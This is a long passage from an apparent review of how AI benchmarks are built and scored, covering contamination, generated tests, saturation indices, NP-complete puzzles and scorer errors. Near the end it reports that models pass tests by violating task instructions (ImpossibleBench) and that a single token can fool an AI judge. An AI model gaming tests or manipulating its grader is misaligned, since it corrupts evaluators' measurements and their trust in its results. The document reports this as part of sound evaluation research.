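Web search raised GPT-5's score by 16 to 17 points on three fixed sets of mathematics problems, whose answers are online, but by only 1.5 points on BeyondBench's hard suite. This is good evidence that the answers to BeyondBench's instances can't be looked up. Srivastava and colleagues also report that models scoring over 90% on GSM8K reach only about 50% on generated tasks they call "equivalent", and they infer that fixed benchmarks exaggerate reasoning ability. This comparison is much weaker evidence because, unlike Zhang and colleagues with GSM1k, they did not match the two sets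 for difficulty.

Srivastava and colleagues put the chance of contamination for a single test item, meaning that it matches an instance in the training set, below 0.001 for training sets of up to 10¹² instances. For a test of 1,000 items, the same bound on the chance of at least one match is 1, which guarantees nothing. The real risk is probably much lower, since a trillion instances of one puzzle would be an extraordinary amount of training data.

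However, some of the instance spaces are smaller than the figure of 10¹⁵ suggests. The logic formulas have 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses, so the smallest spaces are close in size to the 56-puzzle example. The N-queens boards have 4 to 12 rows, which gives only nine puzzles unless the generator adds its optional starting conditions. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that popular and duplicated items appear in training data far more often than a uniform model predicts.

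The fixed seed is the more serious gap. All the main results use seed 42 so that every model faces the same problems. Because the program is public, anyone can regenerate the exact test behind the leaderboard. A new seed would solve this, but the old scores would then come from a different test.

### Other ways to generate a test

A planted solution guarantees that an answer exists, so it can't test whether a model recognises a problem that has none. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead generates each problem first, then uses a solver to check whether it has a solution. The benchmark covers 39 types of problem, including scheduling and the construction of graphs with unusual properties. About 31% of its 329 main instances have no solution, and a model only has to recognise this, so a program that always answers "no solution" would score 30.7%. Three of the 12 models scored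 lower than that without tools. When given a way to run code, including general-purpose solvers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 18.5% to 70.5% and GPT-5.5 from 66.9% to 80.9%.

The solver also limits what the benchmark can contain, because Pati and colleagues drop any instance it can't settle within an hour. Planting has no such limit, since the generator starts with a known solution.

Pati and colleagues' generator could produce new instances indefinitely, but they publish fixed files made from fixed seeds, which can leak like any other test. They do this because two draws with the same settings can differ in difficulty, so scores from different draws aren't strictly comparable. An evaluator could avoid this problem by giving every model the same new draw, but would have to pay to retest the older models each time, and some may no longer be available. *DiscoGen* (2026), which describes a generator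 of machine-learning research tasks, likewise includes a fixed subset for comparing systems, DiscoBench, which is open to contamination.

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hides logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. In one example, a photo caption gives the mark on a crate as "Halden", and a damaged page implies that whenever the mark is Halden, the watch rotation is 4. In one version of each puzzle, the model receives only the documents and must work out what the question is before answering it.

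The generator creates the facts first, then adds clues until no other set of facts fits them. To prove that the solution is unique, it adds a condition that rules out the intended solution, and a solver confirms that no solution remains. A separate brute-force search must give the same result. The generator also checks that every clue is necessary, meaning that removing any one of them would allow a second solution.

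Eisner tested 25 models on 600 instances. Without a stated question, success rates ranged from about 4% to 80%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. GPT-6 Sol did better without the question than with it. Content filters, rather than poor reasoning, explain some of the low scores. They blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts.

These puzzles have a definite answer that a program can check, but scientific analysis often takes many steps, and it may be useful to know which ones went wrong. PARAMETR-Bench, a small framework for generating physics tasks, creates the grading criteria along with the data. One task involves measuring the redshifts of galaxies, which indicate how much their light has been stretched. The generator sets the redshifts, so it can fill in a template with each galaxy's name, the correct value and an acceptable range. The criteria always match the data, but a bug in the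 generator would affect all of them. A language model does the grading and can also make mistakes.

PARAMETR-Bench also includes an experiment on leaks. Its developer has published one set of seeds and the resulting data, hoping they will enter the training data of future models, and has withheld another set. If later models do better on the published set, they have probably memorised it. With four tasks and four seeds in each set so far, the experiment would detect only a large difference.

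A program can also produce new items by rewriting old ones. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of harder problems up to olympiad level. A language model changes the numbers, conditions or story of a problem without solving it, and a screening step removes contradictory or unclear results. Another model translates the new problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A third model searches for a proof of the answer, and Lean rejects invalid proofs. Finally, the proved answer must be the quantity the problem asks for.

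All the problems that survived had correct answers, compared with only 80% to 87% of the MATH problems produced by three earlier rewriting methods. This is partly true by definition, because a problem survives only if it passes the checks, but human reviewers also agreed with the verdicts on a sample of 2,400 problems from the four methods. The translation is the weak point, because Lean proves the formal version of the problem and only a language model, queried three times, checks that this version matches the wording in the test.

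This reliability reduces coverage. The method produced a rewritten version of 88% of the GSM8K problems but only 59% of the MATH problems. It failed more often on harder problems, so the surviving set is easier than the original. Score changes are also hard to interpret. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21 points on the easiest level of MATH, but some models improved, often because the new wording was clearer. Nobody knows how many rewrites the language model could produce, or how likely each one is, so the collision bound doesn't apply.

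### Training on the generator

Unlimited instances are as useful for training as they are for testing. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released more than 100 generators with verifiers for training models. A model attempts the generated problems, the verifier marks its answers, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 such environments, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) presents another broad collection.

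A developer can do the same with a benchmark's own generator. The collision bound doesn't protect against this, because the model doesn't need to have seen any test instances. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts this as "domain-level contamination", in which the training data comes from roughly the same distribution as the test.

Srivastava and colleagues measured how much it helps. They trained five models on 66,000 BeyondBench instances from one seed and tested them on another. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 36.1% to 57.4% overall, which put it ahead of the untrained Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times its size, at 53.4%. A fifth of the data was enough for more than half of the gain. The model improved from 61.6% to 89.2% on the easy suite and from 30.3% to 68.4% on the medium suite, but only from 16.4% to 28.6% on the hard suite. (These three final scores average 62%, not 57%, so the reported figures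 don't quite agree.)

Generating new problems clearly limits how much training can inflate a score, since training the same model on MATH's test items raised its MATH score from 52.4% to 97.8%. But a 21-point gain is enough to reorder a leaderboard.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the hard suite will stay hard even after such training because its problems are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because NP-completeness describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, and many of these instances are small. A formula with eight variables, for example, has only 256 possible answers to try. One task in the suite, finding the cheapest order in which to multiply a chain of matrices, isn't NP-complete at all, and BeyondBench checks the answers with a standard fast method.

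Their better reply is that training on the generator isn't cheating. They claim only to prevent the memorisation of exact instances, and say the benchmark should measure whether a model has learned a general strategy from similar problems. This is reasonable up to a point, since someone who practises Sudoku and then solves a new one has learned to solve Sudoku. *RLVE* similarly argues that although a short program would sort a list far more reliably, its sorting tasks are meant to teach the reasoning behind sorting.

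However, a model may learn patterns in a generator's output instead of a method for solving the problem. The 3SAT generator described earlier produces one such pattern. For any three variables it allows seven clauses, and in four of them a given variable appears in the form, plain or negated, that is true in the planted solution. A model can therefore guess that a variable is true if it appears plain more often than negated. Each variable appears in about 12 clauses, which makes the guess right roughly two-thirds of the time.

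The owner can remove this clue by making each clause that agrees with the planted solution in only one part twice as likely to be drawn as any other clause. A model that relied on counting would lose its advantage, while one that had learned to search for a solution should be affected much less. Eisner concedes that EnigmaForge has a similar weakness, because its clues follow patterns that a model could learn by training on the generator.

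### How far the training carries over

A model can learn a genuine method for solving 3SAT without getting better at other tasks. A higher score on generated puzzles is evidence of better reasoning if training on them also improves performance elsewhere. Otherwise, it mostly shows that the developer chose to train on those puzzles.

Stojanovski and colleagues found that training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on one type of problem could substantially improve its scores on some other types, but not all. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra slightly lowered its score on ARC-style visual puzzles, from 6.5% to 4.2%. Some of the gains may come from learning to give answers in the format the scorer accepts, which would help most where the original score was close to zero.

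Established benchmarks are a better test because they come from outside the collection. Training on generated mathematics raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH by 9.7 points, but Llama-3.2-3B's by only 1.1. Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is less than the margin of error.

The most striking gain comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle, with no mathematics at this stage, and tested it on 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The first seven percentage points came from imitating a stronger model's worked solutions to the puzzles, so they may reflect that model's style of reasoning as much as the puzzles. Reinforcement learning on the puzzles added six points, and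 also rewarding correct solutions that took an unusual route added the last seven.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model 70% to 80% less likely to propose a hypothesis or abandon a failing approach on the mathematics problems, and the extra reward largely restored these behaviours. The training method therefore seems to matter as well as the choice of puzzles. The model also had a good deal of mathematical knowledge before the experiment, so the puzzles probably taught it to use that knowledge better.

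Other experiments found much less carry-over. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems brought a model to about 97% on a logic test, while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that puzzle training often helped with mathematics but had inconsistent effects on programming.

The breadth of the training may explain some of the disagreement. *Gym-V* (2026) finds that, among generated visual tasks, training on varied categories such as pattern completion and planning improved performance on other categories the most. Training on geometry tasks, many of which only required reading a single quantity off a picture, helped least and sometimes reduced it. The models had learned a default strategy that was wrong for other tasks.

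Training on a generator can therefore produce real and fairly general improvement, but the amount of improvement varies too much to infer from the score on that generator. Comparing a model that has trained on the generator with one that hasn't is especially risky. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 57.4% shows that it became good at BeyondBench, but doesn't show that it reasons better than the 72-billion-parameter model it overtook.

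A benchmark can reduce the problem by keeping some kinds of task for testing only, as *DiscoGen* does. In one experiment, researchers tuned an AI research agent's instructions on different numbers of generated tasks. Instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better, including in fields left out of the tuning. Improvement in those fields is much stronger evidence of a general method than success on new instances of a familiar task. But this holds only if developers haven't trained on the reserved tasks, which a public generator cannot ensure.

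## Can a benchmark stay hard as models improve?

A generator can supply endless new problems, but they don't help rank models if every strong model solves them. A lasting benchmark also needs room for scores to rise, and most benchmarks run out of it.

### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for 14 properties, such as age, size and whether the test items are public. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level anyone has reached. They call it stagnated when the scores are too close to tell apart but still have room to improve, in which case a better kind of model may bring the differences back.

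Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is the uncertainty in the gap that comes from having a limited number of items. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with this uncertainty, and close to 0 when it is large. The usual formula for SE divides by the number of items, n, before taking a square root. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results:

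SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (S of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

The saturation index S depends heavily on the choice of √n rather than n. For a benchmark with 1,000 items whose best and fifth-best models score 95% and 93%, S is 0.89 (high saturation) with √n but 0.03 (low) with n. Switching to n moved 82% of the benchmarks into a different one of the five bands, although their order changed little. The index also takes the best score as the ceiling, so it does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated means that, by a cautious standard, their top five models are hard to tell apart.

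Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, which the formula partly guarantees because extra items reduce SE.

Hiding the test items had no measurable effect on saturation. This is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, but it fits the fact that secrecy only guards against memorisation. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better than others of a similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues caution that the groups differ in age, which makes the effect hard to isolate. They gave ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark that had lasted, but by November 2026 ten entries on ARC Prize's leaderboard had each scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 set of grid puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6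 Astra* (2026) reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems written by experts. Expert curation probably delays saturation but doesn't prevent it.

### Easy items and defective ones

An overall score doesn't show which items still separate models. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models of varying strength on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine text and images. For 49.7% of the items, average accuracy across the models was above 90%. These items add to the cost of running a test but reveal little about which model is better.

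Human reviewers checked the 695 items on which every model was marked wrong and found that 27.8% were defective. Some had a wrong answer in the key, some were ambiguous, and some had a scorer that rejected correct answers written in another form. A defective item can stay "hard" indefinitely, because better reasoning doesn't help a model match a wrong key.

Deleting a benchmark's easy items to make it harder therefore raises the share of defective items among those left. Yuan and colleagues removed items that models could answer without the picture, then those that nearly every model solved. They found that 1,569 of the remaining 8,831 items (18%) were defective. Removing these too left a test less than a third of the original size, which ranked models in almost the same order as the original and had a top score of 66.8%. But they chose the items based on what current models get wrong, so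 the added headroom will shrink as models improve.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) proposes answer pooling, a way to make existing multiple-choice items harder. If a benchmark has five questions about one story, with four options each, answer pooling puts all 20 options in a single list and has the model match each question to one of them. The chance of guessing all five answers falls from about 1 in 1,000 (1 in 4⁵) to about 1 in 1.9 million (1 in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16).

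All 18 models tested did worse with pooled answers. On questions about long passages, Qwen2.5-7B lost 24 percentage points, apparently because it had been ruling out implausible options instead of recognising the right one. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model on text, lost only 1 to 8 points across four benchmarks, so pooling adds little difficulty for the strongest models. A variant that deletes some of the correct answers adds more. When two of the five answers were missing and the model could reply "none", Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an answer for 17% of the unanswerable questions and replied "none" to 20% of the answerable ones.

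These methods get more use out of a fixed set of items. Designers can delay saturation for longer by adding a difficulty setting, using a score with no natural maximum, or making models compete with each other.

### NP-complete problems

NPPC, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, bases its difficulty setting on the theory of computation. A problem is in the class P if some method solves every instance in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size, n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list is in P. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one as quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP.

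An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. 3SAT is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home within 500 kilometres. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

The distance limit in the salesman problem makes checking easy, because a program only has to add up the distances. Checking that a route is the shortest possible is much harder. Yang and colleagues leave out such optimisation problems for this reason, although *NPHardEval* (2023), an earlier benchmark of 900 questions, includes them.

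NPPC has generators for 25 NP-complete problems, including packing items into bins and colouring the points of a network. The model must produce a solution rather than a yes-or-no answer, which it could guess. Most problems have about ten difficulty levels. For 3SAT, these run from 5 variables and 5 clauses to 80 variables and 80 clauses.

Yang and colleagues tested ten models, the newest from early 2025, on 12 of the problems, with 90 instances at each level. All the models got worse as the level rose. On 3SAT, most of the larger models fell from at least 80% to nearly zero, and DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, fell to 15% or less. Yang and colleagues conclude that NPPC can push advanced models below 10%. But some models did better on certain problems. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved more than half of the hardest instances of one problem, which involves finding a short string that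 contains a given set of shorter ones.

The 10% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmark's designers chose the levels partly by testing models on them, aiming for success rates above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10. They deny that this is circular, saying that experts set the sizes first and the models' results only helped to order similar settings and avoid useless ones. This is a sensible way to build a scale, but the low scores at the top were a design target, so they are weak evidence of the limits of language models. The spread between models is more informative, with overall scores ranging from 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1.

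Yang and colleagues planned to add GPT-5 and other newer models in a later update. Recent models do much better on problems of the same type. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) compares NP-complete problems with paired problems in P. Twelve models averaged 35.4% on the NP-complete problems and 63.8% on the problems in P. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68.4% and 94.4%.

### Why typical instances can be easy

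NP-completeness describes a problem's worst case. Even if no fast method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, the instances on which a given fast method fails may be rare or very large, so a generator can produce many instances without producing a hard one.

3SAT shows how much the difficulty can vary. Suppose a generator draws clauses at random, without planting a solution. A given assignment of true and false to the variables fails a clause only if all three parts are false, so it satisfies one clause with probability 7/8 and m clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. With 80 variables, there are 2⁸⁰ ≈ 10²⁴ possible assignments. If there are 80 clauses, about 1 in 44,000 assignments satisfies them all on average, so solutions are plentiful. If there are 342 clauses, the average falls to about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹, and many formulas have no solution.

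Formulas with few clauses are easy because almost any sensible search finds a solution. Formulas with many clauses are also fairly easy, because a search soon runs into contradictions that prove there is no solution. The hard ones are in between. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts the critical ratio at about 4.267 clauses per variable, where a random formula is as likely to have a solution as not. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reports that a standard solver working on formulas with 75 variables made the most guesses near this ratio.

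NPPC's 3SAT levels all have exactly one clause per variable, far below the peak in difficulty. At level 10, each variable appears in three clauses on average, and about a third of the variables appear only in plain form or only negated. A solver can safely give each of these variables the value that satisfies its clauses, which satisfies roughly half of the formula's clauses. More variables then appear in only one form, and repeating the step usually solves the rest. A patient person could do this by hand, so the instances are long but not hard in the way NP-completeness suggests.

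Yang and colleagues argue that what is hard for a solver need not be hard for a language model, which relies on learned patterns and can lose track during a long calculation. The failures of early 2025 models support this argument, but the argument also undermines the case for using NP-complete problems. If models fail because the calculation is long, then the lack of a fast method isn't what makes the test hard, and it doesn't ensure that the test will stay hard.

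A harness that gives the model a solver can remove the difficulty altogether. An ordinary solver handles 80 variables in a fraction of a second, so the model only has to translate the problem correctly. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) reports that small models using the solver Z3 gave more accurate answers with about 20% of the computation DeepSeek used. Yang and colleagues reply that no tool quickly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. However, they didn't test models with tools, and their point applies only to instances large and hard enough that the tools can't solve them quickly.

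A designer could raise the difficulty until solvers struggle too. But models that use the same solver would then fail at about the same point, and the benchmark would mostly measure the solver, unless a model could write a better one, which would be a valuable ability. Banning tools avoids this problem, but the benchmark then measures how reliably a model works through a long calculation by itself, and few people would use a model without tools for such a task.

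Difficulty settings are not limited to logic puzzles. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) test whether models can read and edit the numerical weights of neural networks. Each difficulty level L sets a quantity by the formula

v(L) = v₀ × gᴸ,

so every step multiplies it by g. One task is to find "dead" neurons, which never affect the network's output. The model must trace them through 3 layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2. Level 3 would need 27, but the benchmark has a cap of 24. The formula has no limit, but this task runs out of room after two full steps. Marasini and colleagues ran all their tests at the default level, so they have yet to show that the higher levels separate better models.

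### Scores with no natural maximum

Many benchmarks score each attempt as a pass or a fail. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that this causes much of what looks like saturation. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 percentage points in September 2024 but only 3.6 two years later, too little to separate them statistically. No entry solved more than about 80% of the tasks, so the scores had converged well below the maximum.

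For some tasks, the scorer can measure how good a solution is. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants try to find the best solution they can. Contest scores separate its top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When Dong and colleagues instead gave a pass for matching the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became a single group. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but the pass mark didn't show by how much.

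The obvious remedy is a higher pass mark, but Dong and colleagues found that this only moves the problem. Requiring models to match the contest winner split the top ten newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every contest. A graded score worked for both generations. If J is the measured quantity, such as speed, J_base a weak baseline and J_ref a strong human result, a valid solution scores

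s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose that a baseline program processes 1 file per second and an expert's version processes 4. A model's version that processes 2 files per second scores 0.5, and one that processes 8 scores 1.5. The logarithm gives the same credit for each doubling of speed.

The maximum of 3 stops a few unusual tasks from dominating the average, but it also brings back a ceiling. Only 4% of the ALE-Bench runs reached it. Dong and colleagues recommend finding a stronger reference solution when many runs reach the maximum. They also fix and date the baseline and reference so that later versions of the benchmark can share a scale.

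In a smaller experiment, they reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which models use a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate. On one task, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the others made it only 1.3 times faster. With three runs per task, the results are better evidence of differences on particular tasks than of an overall ranking.

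Graded scores don't always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring separated the top ten into four groups, while the graded score separated them into only three. Many tasks also have nothing suitable to measure. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and none of the 30 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified do. Even tasks that aim for speed have a limit, since a program that sorts a list must at least read it.

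Cost is another open-ended measure. Four of the models that tied on Terminal-Bench cost from $0.44 to $2.47 per run. Dong and colleagues report cost separately because a combined score mostly rewarded low cost. Among newer models on ALE-Bench, the combined score correlated negatively with the human contest rating.

### Competition between models

A game between models can't run out of difficulty in the same way, because better players also make better opponents. The Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings. It gives each player a positive skill number, λ, and sets the probability that A beats B at

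λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

Murphy (2026) uses a version of this for *Agent Island*, a game modelled on the television programme *Survivor*. Seven models talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the two that remain. In games with more than two players, a player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of all the players.

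Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 had the highest estimated skill, 5.64, and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10. From these estimates, GPT-5.5 should beat GPT-5.2 with probability 5.64 / (5.64 + 3.10) ≈ 0.65. Murphy's figure is 0.644, which allows for uncertainty in the skill estimates.

These ratings are relative. Multiplying every skill by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a skill of 5.64 can only be interpreted alongside the other players' skills. If every model became twice as persuasive, the ratings might not change. Keeping old models in the pool helps, since a new model that beats GPT-5.2 nine times in ten is measurably stronger. But once new models almost always beat the old one, that comparison is saturated too, and the organiser needs a chain of opponents of intermediate strength. Even then, the ratings don't measure what a model can do outside the game.

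The ratings also depend on which models compete. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer, and the effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists. The three highest-rated models all come from OpenAI, so this favouritism may have raised their ratings. Murphy acknowledges that the formula ignores such effects, and that the ranking could still saturate if the leading models reach similar skill and beat each other about equally often. Public leaderboards are also weaker when developers can choose which versions of a model to enter.

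### How ARC-AGI-3 saturated within months

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a benchmark that seemed hard can become saturated. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every game, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper, reported that leading AI models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

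GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in the harness that preserves its reasoning between moves, but ARC Prize measured 62.7% in the standard harness, where the benchmark still left room for improvement. That room partly reflects how well a model performs without its earlier reasoning, which it would normally keep in everyday use.

The low scores earlier in the year understated the models' reasoning ability for the same reason. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves. Fixing both raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The harness doesn't fully explain the low scores, since GPT-6 Astra did far better even without the fix.

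ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep the benchmark hard. Its score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number a typical successful human needs, and ARC Prize predicted that models might solve the games but would need far more exploration. GPT-6 Astra instead used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The same run scored 98.6%, so the score apparently gives little or no credit for beating the baseline. Move counts could still separate strong models, but the score, like the pass mark on ALE-Bench, stops reflecting those differences near the human level.

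Most models on the leaderboard also score either above 96% or below 11%. ARC Prize observes that leading models usually play efficiently once they understand a game's rules. A benchmark with this pattern gives little warning of progress, because a model that nearly understands the rules can score almost as badly as one that doesn't understand them at all.

### What a score of zero shows

If a benchmark's difficulty is adjustable, its designer can always make every model score zero, so low scores alone don't show that the benchmark is good. Even a perfect reasoner would score zero on problems too large for any computer to solve, so we learn nothing about a particular model from that score. The benchmark also can't rank models when they all fail, just as it can't when they all pass.

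A score of zero at a feasible size suggests that a model's true success rate is low, but it doesn't show how soon models will succeed. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) describes a test from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved none of 200 puzzles of three kinds, so each model's true success rate was probably below about 1.5%. By October, newer models almost always solved one of the three kinds, a sudoku variant called Snowflake, in under a minute. The October puzzles came from a revised generator, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

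Such jumps are less surprising when a puzzle takes many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the answer. It solves a 10-step puzzle about 90% of the time but a 1,000-step puzzle only 0.004% of the time, so it appears completely unable to solve the longer one. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9% using the same method, it solves the 1,000-step puzzle 37% of the time.

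Other zero scores reflect the limits of the test. In NPPC, QwQ-32B often failed because it reached its limit of 7,500 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) before it had finished reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped working through the problem and wrote that it would make "an educated guess". The number of tokens it used rose with difficulty and then fell, so its failures on the largest instances are partly due to stopping early.

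Reporting the instance size at which a model's success rate falls to, say, 50% is more useful. If one model reaches that point at 30 variables and another at 60, the benchmark separates them, even though both would fail at 500. The scale has no fixed maximum, and older models keep their scores when designers add larger instances. This works only if instances become steadily harder as they grow and the harness allows enough text for a full solution.

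Large improvements can look small on problems that are hard in the typical case. If each extra variable doubles the work, a model that can do twice as much work can handle only one more variable, so the benchmark would be very difficult to saturate. If the work grows only in proportion to the problem's size, the same improvement doubles the score, but a model that can run ordinary software may soon solve every instance that fits in a prompt.

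## Can a scoring method avoid accepting wrong answers?

A scorer that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a misleading score when the test is hard. Suppose that a model truly solves a share p of the items, and that the scoring accepts a share f of its failures. The observed score is

p + f(1 − p),

and the share of passes that are false is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. A model that truly solves half the items then scores 51%, and about 2% of its passes are false. On a harder test, where the model truly solves only 3% of the items, it scores 4.9%, and about 39% of its passes are false. The scorer's error rate is the same on both tests, but the harder one produces many more wrong answers for every correct one.

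False positives also hide differences between models. A model that solves 3% of a test is three times as successful as one that solves 1%, but if the scoring method accepted 2% of wrong answers, their scores would be 4.9% and 3.0%. A model that solves nothing would score 2%, which its developer might report as the first progress on a very hard benchmark.

The value of f depends on the model as well as the scorer. A strong model's wrong answers tend to be more plausible than a weak model's, and a model that searches for weaknesses in the scoring will find more of them. An error rate measured on one group of models may therefore not hold for the next.

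### Multiple choice and AI judges

A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. A lucky guess earns credit for an item the model can't solve, as a false positive does, though it isn't strictly a false positive because the chosen option is correct. With f = 25%, a model that knows 3% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 27%, and 89% of its correct answers are guesses.

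An evaluator can correct for the average effect of guessing by estimating true ability as (s − 0.25) / 0.75, where s is the observed score. This removes the bias but not the noise. On a 200-item test, luck typically shifts the observed score by about three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the 2.25 points gained by knowing 3% of the answers. The correction also assumes that models guess blindly, but the experiments with pooled answers showed that they often rule out implausible options first.

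Benchmarks that require free-text answers or record a long series of actions often use another language model as the judge. The judge can recognise a right answer in a form nobody anticipated, but its error rate is hard to measure because someone has to establish the right verdicts independently.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by giving models programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any program that passes must violate the instructions. Language models that judged records of the passing attempts caught 86–89% of them on short programming problems but only 42–65% on tasks in large code projects, which puts f at 11–14% and 35–58% respectively. Today's judges may do better than these 2025 models, especially on ordinary mistakes, since the attempts judged here had already passed the tests.

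Adding a second AI judge doesn't remove the need for human review. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges from different companies review 150 attempts at tasks in web browsers and desktop programs. The judges disagreed on 74 of them, though in some cases only about which of nine kinds of failure had occurred. People still had to review all 74, along with 30 attempts on which the judges agreed.

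A judge also reads text written by the model it is grading, so that model can influence the verdict. Dong, Zhan and Hu cite evidence that a single token can fool a judge. In the scoring system they propose, language models help write the scoring programs but don't grade answers.

### Software tests

For programming tasks, the scorer can run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. This is more objective than a judge's opinion, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. OpenAI found in its audit that tests in SWE-bench Verified were too strict, but they can also be too lenient. Developers wrote them to confirm that one fix worked, and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes in hundreds of other fixes.

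Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how many wrong fixes get through. They strengthened the tests in two stages, with GPT-5 doing most of the writing:

1. GPT-5 wrote extra tests from the bug report and the original fix, then loosened any that depended on incidental details of that fix. A program worked out which lines of code the fix affects, and GPT-5 wrote further tests for lines that no test had run.
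2. GPT-5 wrote deliberately faulty fixes that passed the original tests. Three language models voted on whether each one was really faulty. When a faulty fix also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it.

The researchers then ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, from the 30 highest-ranked systems on the leaderboard. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the lower score is its true success rate, the system failed on 37.8% of the problems, and the original tests accepted wrong fixes on 16.6% of the problems, so f is about 44%.

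In one task, the fix has to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 fixes passed even though they fail when the password is stored as a number. A programmer might call this a minor oversight, so the line between a wrong fix and an incomplete one isn't always clear. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected fixes by hand and classed 47 as having faulty logic and 35 as incomplete.

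The strengthened tests also had errors. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the original fix, so they revised those tests. Their reported false-negative rate of 10.6% is the share of tasks affected, and the share of correct fixes that the tests rejected could be quite different. Without those 53 tasks, there are still 1,683 rejected fixes, about 15% of the total. The other 501 rejections, almost a quarter of all rejections, come from about a tenth of the tasks, so some of the revised tests may still be too strict.

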